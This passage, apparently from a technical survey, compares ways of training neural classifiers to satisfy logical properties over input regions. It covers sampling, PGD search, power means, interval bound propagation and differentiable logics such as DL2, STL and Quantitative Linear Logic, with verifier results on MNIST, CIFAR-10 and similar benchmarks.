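| | Cube, $\epsilon=0.05$ | $10^{-30}$ | 28.49 | 5.00 | 37.96 |
| | Box around rephrasings | $2.0\times10^{-28}$ | 28.74 | 50.09 | 61.57 |

The smallest cubes were easy to verify but nearly useless. For medical queries, they contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. For robot questions, the boxes had about the same volume as the larger cubes but contained more sentences and were easier to verify, so their shape helped. For medical queries, the boxes had 200 times the volume of the larger cubes and contained hardly any more sentences, though the verifiers proved many more of the boxes. The test also favours the boxes, because the programs that generated the variants used to build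 them were among those that altered the test sentences, so questions from real users might fall inside the boxes less often.

Casadio and colleagues trained networks with PGD inside the boxes, using a separate step size for each coordinate because the sides differ in length. They report that this generally made networks easier to verify than PGD in epsilon-balls or training on the altered sentences did. The best results came from variants generated with Polyjuice, a program that rewrites whole sentences.

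A proof can still guarantee the wrong answer if the box contains sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message that ended by asking whether the chatbot was human, and one of the rephrased messages asked only whether it enjoyed conversation. If a box includes that message, the property requires the classifier to treat it as asking whether the chatbot is a robot. Casadio and colleagues shrink boxes to exclude known sentences of the other class, but they cannot do this for sentences that nobody has collected.

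## Ways to approximate "for all" during training: sampling, search, averaging and bounds

Training a network to satisfy a property over a region, such as a ball around an image or a box around several wordings of a question, requires the highest loss inside that region. Computing this exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so training uses an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the property can appear to hold when it fails somewhere in the region, and if it is too high, the property can appear to fail when it holds.

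The small network from the discussion of Lipschitz bounds illustrates both errors:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

It computes $|x|$, so its maximum is 1, at both ends of the interval. The property is that the output never exceeds a limit $c$, which holds exactly when $c$ is at least 1.

| Method | Estimated maximum | Limits judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from 0 | 0 | Passes limits from 0 up to 1 |
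| Average over the interval | 0.5 | Passes limits from 0.5 up to 1 |
| Highest of 10 random points | 0.91 on average | Passes limits from the estimate up to 1 |
| Highest value after ignoring the worst 1% of inputs | 0.99 | Passes limits from 0.99 up to 1 |
| Gradient search from any other point | 1 | None |
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | Fails limits from 1 up to 2 |

### Random sampling

The highest loss among random points cannot exceed the true maximum. If a share $p$ of the region violates the property, $n$ independent random points all miss the violations with probability $(1-p)^n$. In the example, a limit of 0.95 gives $p=0.05$, so ten points all miss with probability 60%, and a hundred with probability 0.6%. Finding a violation with 95% probability takes about $3/p$ points.

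This becomes hopeless in high dimensions. Take 784 inputs, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and average 784 copies of the example:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{784}\sum_{i=1}^{784}|x_i|$$

The maximum is still 1, at the corners of the cube. But at a random point, the large and small coordinates balance out, and the output is almost always between 0.47 and 0.53. With a limit of 0.6, the inputs that violate it lie toward the corners and take up less than $10^{-20}$ of the cube, so finding one would take more than $10^{20}$ random points. A gradient search from almost any starting point finds the maximum by moving every coordinate to 1 or −1.

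Real networks show a similar gap. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) compared random sampling with PGD on CIFAR-10 networks. For an ordinarily trained network, the highest loss among 500 random points around each image averaged about 1.22, as inferred from the paper's figures. PGD found an average loss of 18.14. Training on random changes to the images lowered the average loss PGD found only to 14.24, while PGD training lowered it to 1.41.

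### How a gradient search fails

Gradient search also never overestimates the maximum loss, since it evaluates the loss at actual inputs. In the example, a search starting at 0 stays there because most software sets the gradient of a ReLU to zero at 0, but a search starting anywhere else reaches the maximum. If the network were $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the maximum would be 2, but every search starting to the left of 0 would stop at a local maximum of 1. With ten random starts, the chance that all of them stop there is 1 in 1,024.

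A more serious failure is gradient masking, in which violations remain but the gradient no longer leads to them. The function $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-0.9)$ also has a maximum of 1, but it is flat over 90% of the interval, and a gradient search that starts there cannot move. Training can produce gradient masking by itself, because the training loss falls whether the violations are removed or the search fails to find them. Random sampling that finds higher losses than the gradient search is a warning sign.

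One-step training is especially vulnerable because its attack jumps to the edge of the region, so training can lower the loss at the edge but leave it high inside the region. Suppose the example network's output instead rises to 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$, with the same shape on the left. A single step of size 1 from $x=0.1$ ends at $x=1$, where the output is 0. Steps of 0.1 would reach the peak of 0.5.

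When this happens in a deep network, accuracy under multi-step attacks can collapse suddenly during training. Testing with a multi-step attack during training reveals the collapse, but the training loss does not, because it is computed at the inputs that the one-step attack finds.

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021), Robey, Chamon and colleagues trained an MNIST network on one-step attacks. Its accuracy was 98.1% under that attack but 13.0% under ten steps of PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network lost much less accuracy, with 49.7% under the one-step attack and 40.7% under 20 steps of PGD. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had fallen to 0% in a similar test, so the outcome depends on the network and the training settings as well as the dataset.

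The step size matters for multi-step searches too. Large steps can jump back and forth over a peak, and small ones may not reach it in the time allowed. AutoPGD starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising often enough. If not, it halves the step size and continues from the input with the highest loss so far. Adjusting the step size doesn't help where the gradient is zero.

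DL2's loss for a property is also flat wherever the property already holds, so its gradient there can't guide a search for violations. In one dimension, random restarts soon solve this problem. In the 784-dimensional version with a limit of 0.6, restarts don't help because the loss is zero at almost every random starting point, although following the gradient of $g$ would lead directly to a violation.

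### Averages that emphasize high losses

Some methods replace the maximum with an average that gives more weight to high losses. Rice and colleagues use the power mean, which for a random input $x'$ in the region is

$$\|\ell\|_q=\big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\ell(x')^q]\big)^{1/q}$$

With $q=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum but never exceeds it. In the example it equals $(q+1)^{-1/q}$, which is 0.5 for $q=1$, 0.79 for $q=10$ and 0.95 for $q=100$.

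In high dimensions, even a very large $q$ can leave the power mean far below the maximum. Suppose the loss is $M$ when each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image lies in a particular half of its range within the region, and zero otherwise. The loss is then $M$ on about $10^{-925}$ of the region, so the power mean with $q=1000$ is $M\times10^{-0.925}$, or about $0.12M$.

Random sampling also underestimates the power mean because it rarely finds the high losses that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues instead use a sampling method that starts with uniformly random inputs and uses gradients to gradually favour those with higher losses. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with $q=1000$, this raised the estimate from 1.22 to 4.99, still far below the 18.14 that PGD found.

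Networks can also be trained on this estimate. On MNIST with $q=1000$, doing so reduced the average loss under PGD from 11.65 to 1.65, compared with 3.49 for training on the random-sampling estimate and 0.27 for PGD training. The power mean is therefore a compromise between average and worst-case performance, and a poor substitute for PGD if the aim is to satisfy a property everywhere.

The same formula appears as a logical quantifier in Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, a system for training networks with fuzzy logic. If a condition has truth values $a_1,\dots,a_n$ between 0 and 1, the truth value of "for all" is

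$$1-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-a_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $1-a_i$ as the loss, this is 1 minus the power mean of the losses over $n$ points. For the truth values 1, 1 and 0.4, "for all" has a truth value of 0.8 with $p=1$, 0.65 with $p=2$ and 0.46 with $p=10$, approaching the minimum of 0.4 as $p$ grows. Badreddine and colleagues present $p$ as a way to control how much exceptions count. They warn that the gradient can explode when all the truth values approach 1, so they keep the values slightly below 1.

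Their system can also restrict "for all" to the points that satisfy a precondition. If the precondition is instead written as an implication, points that don't satisfy it count as fully true, so violations elsewhere count for less. In one of their examples, the precondition excludes one of three points, and the condition has truth values of 0.7 and 0.8 at the other two. With $p=1$, the formula has a truth value of 0.75 with the restriction and 0.83 with the implication.

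Logic Tensor Networks differ from region-based training mainly in that a variable stands for a finite list of points, usually the training data. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, object that this ignores the unknown distribution from which the data come. They instead interpret "for all" over an infinite region as the truth value at the worst input, with DL2's PGD search as a special case. Their printed definition integrates over a shrinking ball around that input, but it also needs to divide by the ball's probability, because otherwise the result would always shrink to zero for an ordinary continuous distribution.

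They also show that this worst-case quantifier generally does not commute with "and". For example, DL2's loss for "$x\le0$ and $x\ge0$" is at most 1 on the interval, but the two parts each reach a worst loss of 1, at opposite ends, for a total of 2. Training on one combined property therefore differs from training on the two parts separately. Of the logics they study, only Gödel logic avoids this, because it translates "and" as a minimum of truth values.

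### Requiring the property for most inputs

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) replaces "for all inputs" with "for all but a share $\rho$ of inputs". The corresponding objective is a quantile of the loss, the lowest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the region. In the example, this quantile is $1-\rho$, or 0.9 when $\rho=0.1$.

Since the quantile is hard to minimize, they use the average of the worst share $\rho$ of losses, which finance calls the conditional value at risk:

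$$\min_\alpha\;\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max(0,\ell(x')-\alpha)\big]\Big)$$

This is an upper bound on the quantile but not on the true maximum. With $\rho=0.1$, the best $\alpha$ in the example is 0.9 and the bound is 0.95. For each training example, the program draws random inputs, adjusts $\alpha$, and updates the weights using only the inputs whose loss exceeds $\alpha$.

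The table compares CIFAR-10 networks on images whose colour values were each changed by up to 8/255. The third column gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training method | Original images | 99% of random changes | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| For most inputs | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

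Training for most inputs was the best of these methods against random changes and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, but it gave no protection against PGD. The definition allows rare violations, and an attacker can search for them. In the 784-dimensional example with a limit of 0.6, only a share of $10^{-20}$ of inputs violate the property, but an attacker finds one immediately. The weaker property suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if the sampling distribution matches them. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of robustness.

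Robey and colleagues (2022) also prove that relaxing the property can remove most of the accuracy loss it causes. For linear classifiers and two classes of normally distributed data, the loss from requiring robustness to most changes shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any fixed $\rho$ above zero. The loss does not vanish if the requirement covers all changes.

### One constraint for every input

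Robey and colleagues (2021) keep the full "for all" but write it without a maximum. They give each training example a ceiling $t(x,y)$ and require the loss to stay below it throughout the region:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\le t(x,y)\;\text{ for all }x'\in R(x)$$

For fixed weights, the lowest possible ceiling is the worst loss in the region, so this is the objective of adversarial training in another form. Like the repair problem of Boetius and colleagues, it has infinitely many constraints. However, repair allows no violation, while this problem allows the ceiling to be as high as necessary and tries to lower its average.

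In constrained optimization, each constraint gets a multiplier, a weight that shows how much it matters. Here the multipliers for one example form a probability density $\lambda$ over its region, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\lambda}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\big]\Big]$$

Training can now draw inputs from a density that favours high losses instead of looking for one worst input. Robey and colleagues (2021) derive densities of the form $\max(0,\ell(x')-\mu)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ makes the total probability 1. Inputs with a loss below $\mu$ get no weight. In the example, the average loss under this density is 0.67 for $\mu=0$ and 0.93 for $\mu=0.8$. The average approaches 1 as $\mu$ does but never reaches it, so the maximum over densities is strictly a limit.

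Their algorithm, DALE, aims for the density with $\mu=0$, using gradient steps with added noise. Without the noise, these are PGD steps.

DALE also limits the ordinary loss on the original data to a chosen value $b$. A multiplier $\nu$ sets the weight of the ordinary loss, rising while that loss exceeds $b$ and falling once it is below. The theoretical guarantee concerns a version with exact inner maxima. Let $P^*$ be the lowest worst-case loss achievable on the whole data distribution within the limit $b$, and let $\hat D^*$ be the value calculated from $N$ training examples. With high probability,

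$$|P^*-\hat D^*|\le M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\max\big(\zeta_R(N),\,\zeta_N(N)\big)$$

and at least one of the solutions has an ordinary loss of at most $b+\zeta_N(N)$ on new data. Here $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, $\alpha$ measures how well the available networks can imitate mixtures of each other, and $\bar\nu$ is the larger of two optimal multipliers. The terms $\zeta_R$ and $\zeta_N$ are sampling errors for the worst-case and ordinary losses, which shrink as the number of examples grows.

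Under this guarantee, good results on the training examples carry over to new ones. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best weights for a given multiplier and that the inner maximum is exact, so it does not show that a search or sampling method finds the worst input in each region.

On CIFAR-10, DALE with $b=0.8$ reached 85.0% ordinary accuracy and 50.1% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for PGD training. Robey and colleagues (2021) attribute this improvement partly to adjusting $\nu$ during training, but their results give only limited support for that explanation. With $\nu$ fixed at 0.1, the network reached 86.4% and 49.5%, better on both measures than adaptive DALE with $b=0.5$ (86.0% and 48.4%).

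### Interval bounds step by step

Sampling, search and averages all tend to underestimate the worst loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead gives an upper bound, using interval arithmetic as in Lin and colleagues' car example. It describes each range of values by its centre $m$ and its radius $r$, half its width. In the example:

1. The input lies between −1 and 1, so $m=0$ and $r=1$.
2. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns these into $Wm+b$ and $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The first layer computes $x$ and $-x$, which both range from −1 to 1.
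3. A ReLU applies to each end of a range separately. Both ranges become 0 to 1.
4. The last layer adds the two values, which gives a range from 0 to 2.

As in the car example, the result is too high because no single input produces both extremes. One of the two hidden values is always zero. Splitting the interval at 0 gives each half the exact bound of 1.

For a classifier, IBP calculates how far each rival class could outscore the correct one, using the upper bound $\overline{s}_k$ on the rival's score and the lower bound $\underline{s}_y$ on the correct class's score:

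$$L_{\text{IBP}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{\overline{s}_k-\underline{s}_y}\Big)$$

This bound is at least as large as the highest cross-entropy in the region. If $\overline{s}_k$ is below $\underline{s}_y$ for every rival, this proves that the label cannot change within the region. Training that minimizes such a bound is called certified training.

The bound changes what the network learns. Suppose the example has adjustable weights, $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $a,b\ge0$, and its output must be at most 1. The true maximum is the larger of $a$ and $b$, so $a=b=1$ meets the requirement. But the interval bound is $a+b$, so training reduces the weights until their sum is 1, for example to $a=b=0.5$. If fitting the data requires slopes of 1 on both sides, this reduces accuracy for no benefit. If it requires a slope only on the right, training can set $b$ to zero, which makes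 the bound exact.

In practice, training with tighter bounds has given worse results than training with looser ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations from earlier work. The first is that tighter bounds can make the objective discontinuous and harder to minimize. The second is that training with IBP produces networks for which interval bounds are fairly tight.

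### Combining attacks and bounds

Attacks underestimate the maximum and interval bounds overestimate it, so recent methods combine them. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum, $\alpha L_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{PGD}}$. In the example with $\alpha=0.25$, the sum is 1.25 if the search succeeds and 0.5 if the search stays at 0. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around the input that an attack finds. A box from 0.6 to 1 gives the exact maximum of 1, while a box from −0.2 to 0.2 gives 0.4.

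The combined value can therefore be above or below the true maximum, so a low training loss no longer proves that the property holds, and a verifier has to check the finished network. The benefit is that training regularizes the network less than pure IBP does but still makes it easier to verify.

Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on the originals, and adds the IBP loss. Both networks have the same seven-layer architecture, so attack-based and certified training can be compared directly. All figures are percentages of test images unless stated otherwise.

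| Dataset and radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Attack-based | 99.43 | 93.83 | 0 of 10 images |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Attack-based | 88.67 | 72.41 | 0 of 10 images |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attack-based | 73.55 | 41.99 | 0 of 10 images |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
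| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Attack-based | 46.78 | 33.16 | 0 of 10 images |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 20 points at the larger radius, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only about 5 points. On MNIST, it improved accuracy under attack. Its main advantage is that the share of images proved robust is close to the share that withstand attack, so few images remain undecided.

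The zeros for attack-based training are imprecise. Melis and colleagues tried ten images per network, and the verifier proved none within 1,000 seconds each. With only ten images, the true share of provable images could be as high as about 26%, and running out of time does not disprove robustness. Attack-based training can also produce networks that are provably robust at very small radii. *Veriphi* (2026) reports 94% verified accuracy for PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.001, about an eighth of 2/255, and almost none for IBP training. But its IBP networks may have been poorly tuned, since their best MNIST result was 78% at a radius of 0.08, while AD-CERT reached 98.53% at 0.1.

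Certified training has progressed more slowly than the newest results suggest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, pure IBP reaches a proved accuracy of 35.28%, 0.56 points below AD-CERT. SortNet, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz limit, reaches 40.39%. AD-CERT leads the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet by only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) show how much such comparisons depend on tuning. They searched systematically for each method's best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. Older methods improved substantially, and at a radius of 8/255 all the methods they tested performed similarly. At smaller radii, SABR generally had better ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP better certified accuracy.

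They also criticize the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they instead held back a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training data to choose settings, the test results were consistently worse, and they conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated performance. Training on less data may explain part of the drop.

### Bounds for other formulas

These benchmarks all concern classification robustness, but interval bounds can apply to other properties. DL2's loss for "$t\le t'$" is at most $\max(0,\overline{t}-\underline{t}')$. DL2 translates "and" and "or" into operations that never decrease when the loss of a part increases, so replacing each part's loss with an upper bound gives an upper bound on the loss of the whole formula. ART, Lin and colleagues' method for aircraft networks, does this with a maximum for "and" and a minimum for "or".

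The bound can be very loose when a property contains "or". In the example network, the statement "$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le0$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le0$" is true for every input, so its DL2 loss is zero everywhere. But the interval upper bound on each part's violation is 1, so the bound for the whole formula is $1\times1=1$. Using a minimum instead of the product also gives 1. The aircraft property has this structure too.

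Splitting the interval at 0 solves this problem too, because one part of the statement then holds throughout each half. Splitting is practical for an aircraft network with five inputs, where halving every dimension once gives 32 boxes. For an MNIST image it would give $2^{784}$ boxes, so a training program has to use either a few useful splits or a loose bound.

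## Experiments of 2023 to 2026: what the choice of logic adds when the search is the same

How well a trained network satisfies a property depends on the logic that translates the formula into a loss, the weight of that loss, and the search for counterexamples. To measure the effect of the logic, an experiment has to handle the search and the weight the same way for every logic. The first comparisons did this only partly.

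### Early comparisons, without a gradient search

Ślusarz and colleagues compared DL2 with four fuzzy logics and with STL. STL here refers to the translation rules that Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed in 2020 for Signal Temporal Logic, a language for statements about signals over time. One property they examined is shadow-lifting, which holds if making any part of an "and" truer makes the whole truer. Gödel logic lacks it because its "and" takes the minimum of the parts. Both "0.1 and 0.2" and "0.1 and 0.9" evaluate to 0.1, so improving the second part does not reduce the loss. DL2's sum and STL have shadow-lifting, but the result of STL's "and" depends on how its parts are grouped.

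They then trained a two-layer MNIST network for output-distance robustness with the different losses, varying the weight of the logical term. They searched for violations by random sampling instead of PGD. They call these tests preliminary and report only that the results broadly match earlier trends. Random samples miss most violations in 784 dimensions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the logics compare under attack.

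Flinkow and colleagues (2023) applied each formula to the training images without any search. They tried 15 weights for every logic and kept the one with the best combined result. For a class-similarity property on CIFAR-10, the chosen weights were 0.4 for DL2 and 6 for the fuzzy Łukasiewicz logic. DL2 raised satisfaction from 48.65% to 52.21%, and Łukasiewicz logic raised it to 87.75%. Flinkow and colleagues warn that a poor choice of weight can make a supposedly bad logic beat a supposedly good one, so the 35-point difference may not come from the logic.

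### A shared PGD search

In 2024 the same team removed both weaknesses. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, used PGD for every logic and let GradNorm adjust the weights during training. For output-distance robustness the formula is a single comparison, so only its translation differs. With $m$ for the largest change in any class's probability and $\delta$ for the limit, the losses are

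$$\text{DL2: }\max(0,\,m-\delta)\qquad\qquad \text{fuzzy: }\frac{\max(0,\,m-\delta)}{|m|+|\delta|}$$

The fuzzy version measures relative violations, which solves DL2's problem with units. It also gives more weight to images that are close to satisfying the limit. With $\delta=0.01$, DL2's slope is 1 for every violation, while the fuzzy slope is about 22 at $m=0.02$ and 0.08 at $m=0.5$. This weighting suits a score that counts how many images satisfy the limit.

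On German traffic signs, satisfaction rose from 28.45% to 56.46% with DL2 and 68.76% with the fuzzy loss. On MNIST, it rose from 32.37% to 95.42% with DL2 and 96.58% with the fuzzy loss, with no loss of accuracy. The MNIST setting is puzzling because it lets each pixel change by 0.8. If pixels ranged from 0 to 1, every region would contain the same uniformly grey image, so all the images that satisfied the property would get almost the same output. The pixels may have been on another scale. Many programs rescale MNIST to unit variance, and a change of 0.8 on that scale would be about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

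A second property required the total probability of each group of traffic signs to be close to 0 or 1 throughout a region. Gödel logic raised satisfaction from 22.15% to 99.39%, the highest of any logic, although it lacks shadow-lifting. Prediction accuracy fell from 56.73% to 34.76%, and it fell further with the other logics.

The experiment used the same search algorithm for every logic, but each logic's own loss guided the search. If a loss guided the search poorly, the search would find few violations, and the logic could score well for that reason alone.

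### The first proofs

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) added a verifier, Marabou, in a poster with the same title. They trained MNIST networks to keep the correct class's output above a threshold when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, then ran Marabou on 500 test images for at most 30 seconds each. Their percentages exclude images on which Marabou timed out. The table includes these images and gives counts out of 500.

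| Training | Change per pixel | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 3 | 441 | 56 |
| | 0.4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| DL2 | 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 |
| | 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 |
| | 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 |
| Fuzzy | 0.2 | 368 | 29 | 103 |
| | 0.3 | 157 | 144 | 199 |
| | 0.4 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

Training with either loss made a large difference, but the attack results greatly exaggerated it. PGD found no counterexample for any test image with the DL2 or fuzzy networks, yet Marabou disproved the property for more than half of its sample at 0.4. For the ordinary network, PGD found no counterexample on 79.68% of images, although Marabou found one for every image it checked.

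The poster reports satisfaction at 0.4 of 20.51% for DL2 and 9.22% for the fuzzy loss. With the unresolved images included, the property holds for between 14.6% and 43.4% of images with DL2, and between 5.4% and 46.8% with the fuzzy loss. The first range lies entirely within the second, so the experiment does not show that DL2 was better.

### The design of Quantitative Linear Logic

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" can be associative (indifferent to grouping), idempotent ("$a$ and $a$" has the same value as "$a$") and shadow-lifting all at once. A short argument shows the conflict. Let $c$ be the value of "$a$ and $b$". Then

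$$a\land c=(a\land a)\land b=a\land b=c=c\land c$$

If the value always rises when one part rises, $a$ must equal $c$. The same argument gives $b=c$, so the rules are compatible only when $a=b$.

Each logic gives up something. Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting and STL lacks associativity. DL2 is not idempotent, since repeating a condition doubles its loss. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) also gives up idempotence, but repeating a condition adds only $\frac1p\log 2$, which is 0.139 at a hardness of $p=5$. It translates "and" as the log-sum-exp described earlier, with lower values truer, and "or" as its mirror image:

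$$a\cup^p b=-\frac1p\log\big(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}\big)$$

Suppose one requirement has the value 0.4, which means it is violated, and another has −0.2, which means it holds. At $p=5$, "and" has the value 0.410, and 95% of its gradient goes to the violated requirement. "Or" has the value −0.210, and 95% of its gradient goes to the requirement that holds. Neither share is ever zero, so every part of the formula keeps influencing training.

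Flinkow and colleagues (2026) prove that a formula holds exactly when its value is at most zero, but only for infinite $p$. At $p=5$, the "or" of two requirements that each fail by 0.1 has the value −0.039, as if one of them held. A negative training loss therefore does not prove that such a property holds, even at a single input.

### Results for classification robustness

Flinkow and colleagues tested QLL against DL2, STL and fuzzy logics with the same networks, AutoPGD settings and balance of gradients. They trained five networks per logic from different random seeds, then attacked each network twice, guiding the attack first with the logic used in training and then with QLL. The table covers the requirement that the correct MNIST digit keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. The figures are mean percentages, with standard deviations for the last two columns.

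| Training | Accuracy | Random inputs | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 6.2 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

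The unresolved images do not explain QLL's lead. Counting all of them in DL2's favour would give DL2 36.8%, but the QLL attack found counterexamples for all but 23.1% of test images, so DL2's true figure is probably no higher than 23.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, QLL reached 23.2% (± 9.6), while DL2 and STL stayed at 0%.

DL2's five percentages have a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 21.6, so one must be at least 46 and the other four must average below 2. One DL2 network was therefore about as robust as the average QLL network, while the others were hardly robust. DL2's loss can lead to a good network but usually did not, which suggests that it is hard to optimize.

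A simpler explanation for the fuzzy results is that a fuzzy truth value cannot exceed 1, so once every comparison holds, the loss is flat and the search cannot move. The Gödel attack found no counterexample for 94.7% of images, almost the same as the 95.3% satisfaction on random inputs, so it apparently did little more than test its random starting points. The training search used the same loss, so these networks in effect trained on random noise, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already found to give little protection. If the Gödel loss also guided the 2024 test on traffic signs, Gödel logic's 99.39% result there is in doubt too.

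The experiment therefore used the same search algorithm and settings for every logic, but the quality of the search still varied. A cleaner test would use a single loss, such as QLL's, to find the training inputs and vary the logic only in the weight update. Flinkow and colleagues used the same attack for every logic only when testing finished networks.

### A property without connectives

The threshold property shows how much a logic can gain without any "and" or "or". The correct class's raw score $s_c$ must be at least $\delta$, so the formula comes down to one comparison:

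$$\text{DL2: }\max(0,\,\delta-s_c)\qquad\qquad \text{STL and QLL: }\delta-s_c$$

The only difference is that DL2 cuts the loss off at zero. The table gives the percentage of images for which Marabou proved the property, with the mean unresolved percentage in brackets.

| Dataset and change per pixel | Ordinary | DL2 | STL and QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9 (14.2) | 24.2 ± 10.3 (29.2) | 93.4 ± 9.4 (6.6) |
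| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.6) | 15.2 ± 9.3 (17.8) | 99.0 ± 1.0 (1.0) |

STL and QLL have identical results because their losses are identical. Their advantage over DL2 comes from the range of the loss, not from logical structure. The advantage is partly due to a better search for counterexamples. On MNIST, DL2's own attack found none, but the QLL attack found them for 37.3% of test images. The rest comes from continuing to train after the score passes the threshold, which creates a safety margin. Training DL2 toward a higher threshold than the one to be proved might give it a similar margin.

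These high figures are also weak evidence of robustness in the usual sense, because the label can change even when the raw scores meet the threshold. On Fashion-MNIST with the same pixel changes, QLL's networks reached 99.0% on the threshold property but only 23.2% when trained to keep the label correct.

### What the connectives add

Range alone doesn't explain the results, because STL has the same unlimited range as QLL but reached 0% on classification robustness. The main difference there is how the two translate "and", although the STL formula also leaves out the comparison of the correct class with itself. STL uses a weighted average whose weights depend on the values being averaged. In its original convention, higher values are truer. With a sharpness setting of 5, as in the experiment, two requirements that hold by 1 and 1.5 have a joint value of 1.038. If the second improves to 1.6,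 the joint value falls to 1.028, so training can get a gradient in the wrong direction. The original definition of shadow-lifting allows this because it covers only the case where all the parts are equal. With QLL's "and", the joint value improves whenever any part does.

The evidence for shadow-lifting is mixed. Product logic, the only fuzzy logic in the comparison that has this property, did no better than the others on classification robustness. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments alone cannot give a clear, principled answer about how to design these logics. They use a proof assistant to compare the logics' mathematical properties, which can show how a loss behaves but not how much that behaviour matters in training.

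The remaining properties combine several comparisons. One requires the correct class of a clothing image to score above all three kinds of footwear, and the reverse for footwear images. The others concern photographs of dice. "Not both" forbids predicting two opposite faces, and "exactly one" also requires predicting one face from each opposite pair. This table gives the percentages proved, with STL and QLL both set to 5.

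| Property and change per pixel | Ordinary | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear, 0.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 (1.8) | 31.0 ± 19.0 (36.6) | 25.8 ± 11.9 (35.0) | 87.2 ± 12.3 (12.0) |
| Not both, 4/255 | 12.4 ± 12.1 (5.6) | 13.5 ± 16.2 (4.4) | 73.5 ± 19.0 (0.9) | 69.7 ± 17.4 (2.4) |
| Exactly one, 4/255 | 6.2 ± 6.2 (5.6) | 3.2 ± 3.0 (6.5) | 10.6 ± 9.1 (4.4) | 14.7 ± 10.3 (5.9) |

The clothing results again show a large gap between the share of images on which networks withstood attack and the share for which the property was proved. Networks trained with DL2 withstood the DL2 attack on 99.8% of test images and the QLL attack on 61.8%, but Marabou proved the property for only 31.0%. Networks trained with QLL withstood both attacks on 99.0%, and their accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 87.4% after ordinary training.

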